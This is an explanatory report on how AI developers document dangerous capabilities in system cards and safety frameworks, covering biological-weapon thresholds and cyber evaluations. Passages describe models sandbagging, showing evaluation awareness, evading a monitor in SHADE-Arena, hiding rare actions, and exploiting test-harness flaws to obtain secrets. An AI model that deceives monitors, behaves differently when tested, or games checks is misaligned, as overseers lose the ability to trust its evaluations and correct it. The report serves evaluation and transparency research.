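# How AI developers document dangerous capabilities in system cards and deployment guidance

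## The documents and who writes them

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a document describing what the model can do, how the developer tested it, which dangers came up and what the developer has done about them. This document is usually called a system card, though some companies call it a model card, model report or safety card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, treats all of these as one kind of document.

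The largest developers' system cards cover severe dangers as well as everyday faults such as invented facts. A model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It might also act outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or correct, which is known as loss of control.

Several other documents accompany the system card. A safety framework is the developer's standing policy on severe risks. It names the risks, sets a threshold for each, and specifies what must happen when a model reaches a threshold. Some developers add a separate risk report, and some laws require a transparency report. Deployment guidance is for deployers, the companies and people who use someone else's model in a product or workplace.

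### What each document contains

A developer writes the system card for its own model. McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and outside evaluators who run and review the tests under intense time pressure, because the card has to keep up with a commercial release schedule. Researchers, policymakers, journalists and customers all use the same text.

Most cards start by describing the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, identifies the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts, a design in which each piece of input passes through only part of the network. Cards usually also cover training data, benchmark scores, intended uses, known limitations and the results of safety tests.

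Developers usually release the card with the model, but not always. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no card, a week after a spokesperson had first called one "forthcoming". Cards also change after release. Google notes in the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) that it may revise its cards, for instance to add new evaluations, so the date on a card matters when quoting it.

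Google and Anthropic cover severe dangers in more detail in separate reports. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page explains that Google puts its full evaluation results and safeguard plans in safety reports and summarises them in the model cards. Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, cover the risk from the company's models at the time of writing rather than from a single release.

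The legally required report overlaps with both the system card and deployment guidance. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, though they may include it in the system card. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a model report to the EU's AI Office, so its first reader is a regulator. METR (2025), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, offers companies a template for the Code, with headings for what the model report contains and when to update it.

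Deployment guidance consists of instructions, warnings and recommended settings. Some of it is in the system card, under intended uses and limitations, and the rest is spread across technical documentation and usage policies. A deployer may also have to read more than one card. For example, the Gemini 3.7 Flash card refers readers to an earlier model's card for limitations and acceptable use.

Developers also choose some of the settings themselves. When other companies build software on Grok 4 Fast, xAI automatically filters what users send in and adds a fixed opening instruction that reminds the model of xAI's safety policy, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).

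### From the model card to the safety framework

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and co-authors, proposed that every trained model come with a model card, a short document describing its intended use and its performance for different groups of people. A typical concern at the time was an image classifier that works well on some faces and badly on others, not a model that could plan a cyberattack.

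OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, shifted system cards towards covering severe dangers. In it, OpenAI reported what outside experts found when they tested whether early versions of the model would give dangerous help. OpenAI also described a test in which the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. At the time, OpenAI had no published policy stating how bad a result had to be before it would change the release.

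METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first safety framework, Anthropic's, to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

The promises also covered public reporting. In Seoul, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, and to be open about its risk assessments, according to Fortune. McCaslin and colleagues quote similar promises from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said it would publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deploying. Anthropic promised "key information" on evaluation and deployment, without the sensitive details.

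The card still describes a model, but since developers made these commitments, it also lets outsiders see whether a developer has followed its own policy.

### A threat model and the terms that go with it

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI model would add. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of large AI developers, provides material for an example. Suppose someone with little training in biology wants to make a biological weapon. Written instructions are not enough, because laboratory work takes practical skill. If experts are right that lacking this skill stops most novices, an AI model that can coach a beginner through laboratory procedures removes the obstacle. In this threat model, the actor is the novice, the critical step is the laboratory work, and the AI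 model adds the coaching.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. In the example, testers could give novices a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work, let some of them use the model, and compare the success rates. The difference the model makes is called its uplift. Testers can underestimate a capable model if they put too little effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts to get the model's best performance.

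The threshold is the level of capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds, as METR quotes it, if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offer. The determination is the developer's stated conclusion, after seeing the results, on whether the model has reached the threshold.

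If a model has, or might have, a dangerous capability, the next step is to add safeguards. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, add a classifier (a program that screens the model's inputs and outputs), restrict who gets access, isolate the model from other systems, or monitor its use. The risk that remains after these safeguards is called residual risk.

Integration means that a developer follows a named threat through a test, a determination, a safeguard and a statement of residual risk. Information missing from a document counts as an omission only if a stated standard, a promise, a law or earlier practice would lead a reader to expect it.

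To develop the threat models for its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a November 2025 risk report, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could give attackers enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It drew on published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement. Google DeepMind called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little historical evidence, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios to focus on first.

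### The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR compared in December 2025, tracks three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at Critical poses a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy long worked similarly, tying each capability threshold to required safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced the Risk Reports with it. The company has said it will seek outside review of these reports under certain conditions, according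 to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that compares the policies.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, is the fourth version of Google's policy since May 2024. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a joint domain for automated AI research and misalignment (models whose aims diverge from what people intend). Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April version added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear earlier. Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external deployment. A later version of the same model needs a fresh assessment only if it has meaningfully new or stronger capabilities and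 Google believes these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This rule probably explains some of the very short cards that accompany minor releases.

The risks a framework covers shape the documents written under it. Google's framework has a manipulation domain, so its latest risk report contains a chapter on manipulation. None of OpenAI's three categories covers manipulation, so an OpenAI system card can omit it without breaking the company's policy. Of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed, all include measures to limit misuse of deployed models, nine include capability thresholds, and only seven state an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing.

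### How much the documents differ in form

Google published information about Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, in several places. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026, and a second post by Kavukcuoglu announced public access on 13 October. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the model's card as last updated on 13 October.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents at length, counts 14 pages in the card and 217 in the accompanying safety report. According to his summary, the card covers the training data and hardware, the products that include the model, benchmark scores, intended uses, some general limitations and a summary of the severe-risk assessment.

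Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is long, and is still in its third chapter at page 92. Its cybersecurity part takes up seven pages and covers, in order, threat models, the assessment against the Critical Capability Level, elicitation, outside testing and conclusions. The tests of the safeguards against misuse come in a separate part about twenty pages later, followed by loss of control.

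Other developers divide the material differently. xAI arranged its Grok 4 Fast card by the model's potential for abuse, its "concerning propensities" and its dual-use capabilities, which can serve both harmless and harmful ends. This variety was a practical obstacle for Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), who were trying to condense such documents to about the size of a trading card in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. They gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. Some consisted largely of benchmark scores, while others gave far more space to safety tests or the decision to deploy. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. The average across all 22 documents was under 22,000 words, so those not classed as system cards must be much shorter.

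A reader may need several documents to understand one statement. In the Argon report, Google writes that it "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching a level called Cyber Uplift Level 1. The framework defines that level, the long report contains the evidence, and the 14-page card has only the summary.

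## From a test result to a claim about a dangerous capability

A developer starts with a threat model, chooses a test relevant to it, decides how to elicit the capability from the model, and records a score. The developer then compares the score with a baseline, such as the performance of human experts, and judges whether the model has reached the threshold for a dangerous capability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains an example of every step. The two products share one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, some of which Mythos 5 lacks. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners.

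Anthropic's threat model CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help such people obtain and deploy a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. One test for this is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory virology that include images. To elicit the model's capabilities, Anthropic ran an early version of Mythos 5 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It scored 0.56, compared with an average of 0.221 for experts. Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

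Developers need the most judgement when moving from the comparison point to the threshold. A model that beats virologists on written questions might still fail to get a beginner through the laboratory work, and no formula converts a test score into a measure of that practical help. Anthropic calls a score at or above the expert average "notable" and treats its automated tests as one indicator among several. It relies more on red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and on exercises in which teams use the model to plan a complex project.

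A confident claim about a dangerous capability requires both a sound threat model and a robust way of testing it, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on AI and biological weapons. The review found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods.

### Why it is harder to show that a capability is absent

One convincing success under fair conditions is enough to show that a model can do something. A failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the capability, but the testers may also have chosen the wrong task, written a poor prompt or stopped too early. A developer that claims to have "ruled out" a dangerous capability therefore needs four premises:

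- The test covers the threat, including the steps where real attackers would get stuck.
- The elicitation was strong enough to bring out what a determined user could get from the model.
- The testers made enough runs to catch a success that happens only some of the time.
- The model was not holding back.

Coverage is a particular problem in biology because a developer cannot build a weapon to check whether a model's instructions work. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not validate Mythos 5's biological designs experimentally before launch. Narrower tests are also hard to interpret. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. In one test, the model must design fragments that evade this screening and still assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5 produced viable designs that evaded at least one screening method for 2 of 10 pathogens, but Anthropic is not confident that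 differences in scores on this test would carry over to a real attempt. SecureBio, the organisation behind several of these virology tests, argues in its essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability.

Elicitation can change a result substantially. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic asks a model to complete a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of a second model that monitors it. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded with the standard prompt when the monitor could read its reasoning. Its success rate rose to 9.2% after Anthropic ran an automated search for a better prompt.

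Scoring rules can also understate a model's ability. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 that Anthropic counts as notable and the 0.81 of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that often skipped small steps that earn points, and did not consider it a true loss of capability.

The number of runs matters because a model's performance varies between runs. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails all of 10 runs is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Testers would need 29 runs to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%. An attacker who could make 50 attempts and recognise a good answer would have about a 99.5% chance of getting at least one success.

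Anthropic made eight attempts per model on an RNA sequence design task. One of Mythos 5's attempts produced a better design than the best human participant's. If one in eight is the true rate, another eight attempts would produce no such design about 34% of the time. An average over a few runs is therefore a poor guide to what a user who keeps trying could obtain.

### The virology test in OpenAI's o3 card

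An older case involving the same virology test is OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3, then a leading model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the card alongside the reports for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested that the newer model was no better at solving laboratory problems. SecureBio later published a recommended format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier, single-answer format may be saturated, meaning that more capable models no longer score higher on it.

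OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out. The question sets also differed slightly, so comparing 59% with 44% directly would be misleading. The relevant comparison is between the two models, which scored the same in the easier format but nine points apart in the harder one. Readers of the card had no way of knowing that the single-answer format might fail to show an improvement.

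### Reached, not reached and the wording in between

The simplest determination is "reached", which means the developer believes that the model has the capability. For example, in the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities.

When a developer treats a capability threshold as reached, it decides to apply the stronger safeguards without claiming to have proved that the model needs them. For Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passed the CB-1 threshold, and applied the protections anyway. Anthropic also treats the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

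When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it means that its tests were not good enough, or the results not low enough, to show that the model lacks the capability. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The phrase often accompanies a precaution. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for stronger weapons safeguards, known as ASL-3. It released the model with those safeguards as what it called a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025).

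A "not reached" determination depends on the four premises more than any other determination does. Developers sometimes base it on a comparison with another model that received the same determination. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This saves a lot of testing, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, the comparison no longer supports its conclusion about Sonnet 5.

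Some statements fit none of these categories. Anthropic also described Sonnet 5's help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons as "limited", and said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of people with existing expertise. These statements give some information about the risk, but they do not establish whether the model reached a threshold.

### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

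Anthropic's other weapons threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. This means a well-resourced team could use the model, from design to deployment, in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. In the June card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

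Anthropic considers a harmless planning exercise the strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be past the capability threshold. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist scored higher than all three pairs with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

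Other results supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5 did best of all the models tested at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble correctly, and its performance held up when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data. Its predictions about RNA sequences scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants. Red-teamers called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

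Anthropic weighed this against two weaknesses. Mythos 5 reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also showed poor strategic judgement. It carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them, and its early designs were so optimistic that reviewers repeatedly made it revise them. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic added that models tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes considerable expertise.

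The two statements about Mythos 5 are compatible, because a model can speed up a team of experts without being able to replace an expert the team lacks. It is less certain that the evidence distinguishes these two abilities. The planning exercise had only three pairs on each side, which is too few to measure how much specialist knowledge still matters. Graders also estimated the time saved, and there was no comparison with pairs who worked without the model. Anthropic called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the border.

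One objection is to the threshold itself, which Anthropic had recently reworded. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the definitions used for Mythos Preview, gives the older version, under which a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the company's August 2026 Risk Report, notes that the wording changed from helping to substituting. In his review of the same report, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they come to think a particular case should not count.

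ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of the change drawn from the Claude Opus 4.8 card of May 2026, says that Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. The summary of the older definition gives this some support, because it also describes a model that would have to perform at the level of a world-leading expert or a top research team. But "significantly help" and "significantly uplift" mean nearly the same thing, so Anthropic would have had to argue mainly about how destructive the resulting weapons could be under the old wording, while under the new wording it can argue that the model lacks the necessary expertise.

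Another objection is that the definition makes "not crossed" the easier conclusion to defend. A developer can argue that a model falls short by pointing to one weak step, but showing that the model can replace a specialist from design to deployment requires evidence about the whole process, which the developer cannot safely test. The developer could add warning levels below the threshold and tie them to things it can measure, such as the time a team saves or how often an expert has to correct the model. It would then have to respond to partial evidence under rules it had set in advance.

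Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but still added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict access to advanced biology research. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, this time "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards.

### When a model recognises that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This is a problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in real use. It distorts the score on a capability test only if the model also underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

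Anthropic found a generally high degree of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, including awareness that the model did not put into words. Anthropic used three main measures: patterns in the model's internal activity, a tool that translates that activity into text, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely the conversation was to have been a test. Awareness was lowest in scenarios Anthropic built from real coding sessions. The measures agreed only weakly, so Anthropic could not say whether they captured different kinds of awareness or were noisy.

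To test whether awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed an internal pattern associated with acting differently under observation. With the pattern suppressed, the model mentioned being tested less and misbehaved more across 200 scenarios, many chosen because they had often prompted such mentions. Suppressing two other patterns related to awareness had weaker and less consistent effects. Suppressing some arbitrary patterns as a control also changed the amount of misbehaviour, so the experiment does not cleanly isolate awareness as the cause. The model rarely helped with weapons in any of these tests.

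Anthropic also checked for sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts from tests of AI research, biology and cyber skills. Mythos Preview graded every transcript, and a researcher read the nine it flagged. In two, the version of the model without refusal training decided not to try too hard to evade DNA screening. In six, it considered refusing and then made a real effort. In the last, the model declined to cheat on a benchmark. In other transcripts from the screening test, the model recognised that it was being evaluated and used that as part of its justification for helping, so recognising a test can also make a model look more willing to help than it would be in practice.

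Anthropic concluded that this added some uncertainty but probably did not significantly affect its findings. It argued in part that the most important CB-2 tests were harmless tasks, which gave the model no ethical reason to hold back. This argument does not cover a model that underperforms to avoid new restrictions. The check was also limited because it relied on one Claude model to detect signs of reluctance in another's transcripts, and it sampled none of the tests on which Anthropic based its determinations. Mowshowitz expects awareness to undermine assessments much more if a model is dangerously misaligned.

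A model could also hide a harmful action by taking it so rarely that it never appears during testing. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5 to take a particular harmless action 1% of the time and sampled 4,000 responses in each version of the test. The rate fell to zero when the model had neither a source of randomness nor an explicit hint to create one, which is some evidence that it cannot yet carry out this strategy unaided.

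### The 2025 criticism and the 2026 cards

In 2025, critics argued that developers' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims about safety. They said developers would report that a model had performed well, sometimes better than human experts, and then conclude that it lacked dangerous capabilities without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. Developers rarely stated what result would have led them to a different conclusion. Outsiders also could not tell whether weak elicitation had lowered the scores.

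Reed and colleagues used STREAM, the proposed reporting standard, to assess three of the most detailed reports available. All three failed to meet the same seven of its 23 applicable criteria. None gave full details of elicitation or stated concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

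Anthropic's June 2026 card addresses part of the criticism. It includes human comparison points for several tests, the score Anthropic would consider notable, the number of attempts, and the time and computing resources the model had for the newer biology tasks. Most importantly, it sets out the evidence on both sides of the CB-2 decision, so a reader can disagree with a specific step.

Anthropic still does not say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 exceeded notable scores on the CB-2 tests without reaching the threshold. The weaknesses Anthropic considered most important were in originality and judgement, which have no pass mark. For automated AI research, the company relies partly on unpublished internal measurements of how much AI speeds up its work.

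Outside reviewers can see some material that the public cannot. METR (2026) used such material to review the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. An inadequately supported conclusion can still be correct, and Anthropic reports that METR's tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model had not reached the automated-research threshold.

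Better reporting also cannot fix a test that has become too easy. By June 2026, recent Claude models had exceeded the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, and the company no longer based its determinations on those tasks. In August it assessed an unreleased internal model, Model 2, and wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", as Axios reported. It was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

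## How cyber capabilities are documented

A model's cyber capability is easier to measure directly than its ability to help with biological weapons, because testers can build a private computer network, let the model attack it and watch how far it gets. But each cyber test covers only part of a real attack, and by 2026 the best models were passing many of the tests developers had relied on.

### Threat models for cyber operations

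Many cyber threat models start with an attacker who has little training. The AI model supplies the missing knowledge and troubleshooting, so this person can carry out an attack that used to take a specialist. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), reports that safety frameworks typically cover this danger along with fully automated attacks, which an AI system carries out from start to finish without human help. An automated attacker could work around the clock against many targets at once, without being limited by how much time human experts have.

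Skilled attackers, such as state-backed hacking groups, get less attention. They already know the basics, but they could use a model to search software for flaws faster or to run more operations at once. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks generally do not set thresholds for such groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. OpenAI's framework partly covers them, because its High threshold concerns the obstacles to running cyber operations on a larger scale.

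The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers sustained campaigns for purposes such as espionage, coercion or large-scale financial damage, but excludes ordinary phishing and opportunistic ransomware. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more specific scenarios: a self-spreading exploit that moves through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It looks at whole campaigns because an attacker can split a harmful job into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions and accounts. It also considers attacks that Astra might start without a user's request.

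### What the tests can and cannot show

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or server, and the model has to break in to retrieve it. Success shows that the model has a particular technical skill, but not whether it could run a long campaign, deceive people or adapt when defenders respond, because the designers planned the route to the flag.

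OpenAI's models went from scoring 27% on capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, describes a similar trend on the institute's own cyber tasks, with models progressing from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to tasks in 2025 that typically require ten years of experience.

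Other tests use flaws in real software. In OpenAI's runs of CVE-Bench, the model attacks a web application from outside, without its source code or a description of the flaw. In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a known flaw in an open-source project and must reproduce it. CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 tasks, but reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, so a high score is little evidence that a model can attack operating systems.

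Finding a flaw is also different from exploiting it, which means using it to take control of a program. Anthropic tested exploitation in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, using crashes that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview had 250 attempts to turn them into working exploits and did far better than earlier models. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, however, so the attempts were not independent evidence. Anthropic reran the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. The test environment also lacked the browser's sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, so the results did not show that the model could attack the complete browser.

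A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to plan an attack and link several steps, such as stealing a password on one machine and using it to reach another. Of the cyber evaluations, ranges most closely match the threat model of an automated attack. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's range, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed eight.

A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Under this rule, a model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has about a 56% chance of passing. The pass rate shows what a persistent attacker might eventually achieve, but not how reliably. OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber range has no defenders to notice and stop the model, and that it is tidier than a real network, which makes the right path easier to find. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios, one of which required it to avoid setting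 off too many security alerts.

The model also found weaknesses that the test designers had not intended. In two scenarios, it obtained secrets from a logging service that was part of the test equipment. After OpenAI fixed the problem, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. A real attacker would also exploit such a mistake, so the behaviour is some evidence of skill, but it makes a pass harder to interpret.

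### OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High

In December 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable in cybersecurity but had not reached the High threshold, and expected models to cross that threshold soon. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with reasonably good defences), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations.

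To connect this definition to its tests, OpenAI examined past incidents that caused severe harm. It concluded that each required the attackers to find advanced exploits, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI used CTFs to test for exploits, the cyber range for complete attacks, and CVE-Bench for consistency, and set a "canary threshold" for each. OpenAI does not count a model as High if it misses any of these thresholds, but the tests are too limited to prove that a model that passes them all is High.

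GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Outsiders later disputed whether OpenAI had applied all the safeguards its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used less cautious wording than the system card, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'".

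The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was more dangerous than its predecessor was uneven. The two models performed equally well on the CTFs. On CVE-Bench, which had 34 challenges run three times each, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%, a difference of about three runs. OpenAI had previously decided that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High, so exactly where the pass mark was set could matter a great deal. GPT-5.3-Codex improved much more on the cyber range.

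Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found less improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on Irregular's simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier general-purpose model. It scored slightly below both on vulnerability research, and it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage operations. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran at least one of the older models with different supporting software. Still, these results fit OpenAI's cautious wording better than Altman's.

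### Astra moves from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's next threshold, Critical, is much more demanding. It involves zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention.
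- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It stated the threshold and referred to several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, but gave no scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the evidence that Astra might meet the threshold as preliminary.

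OpenAI determined on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It reported this in *Path to Astra* (2026) and published the full system card two days later. The main evidence came from tests in which Astra had to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra received the source code and standard research tools, and could divide the work among up to 64 sub-agents.

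Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also found previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

These are convincing demonstrations on two targets, but the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI also ran a new internal test, Sandbox Bench, with 22 pieces of software similar to those in its own systems. Astra broke into 10, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one. All but one of the vulnerabilities in the test were zero-days.

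Irregular's results support part of the claim. In a test using real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Irregular may have defined "fully hardened" more strictly or given the model less time. OpenAI does not explain the difference in the card.

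Most of this evidence concerns the condition about zero-day exploits. For complete attacks, the card reports results from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. OpenAI does not state which of the two conditions Astra meets, although its plain-language summary follows the one about zero-days. Meeting either condition is enough, so the determination can rest on the zero-day evidence without the weaker evidence about complete attacks. The zero-day case relies on OpenAI's judgement that success against a browser, an operating system and a varied collection of other software amounts to "many" hardened systems.

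### How Anthropic and Google describe the same risk

Anthropic describes cyber capability mainly by comparing each model with earlier ones. In the card for Mythos Preview, it reports a CyberGym score of 0.83, up from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. In its summary of the later Mythos 5 results, it describes the model as far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gives determinations on the CB-1 and CB-2 weapons thresholds in the same summary, but none on a cyber threshold. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, it reports that the model refused malicious coding requests about as often as recent Claude models did, which measures behaviour rather than skill.

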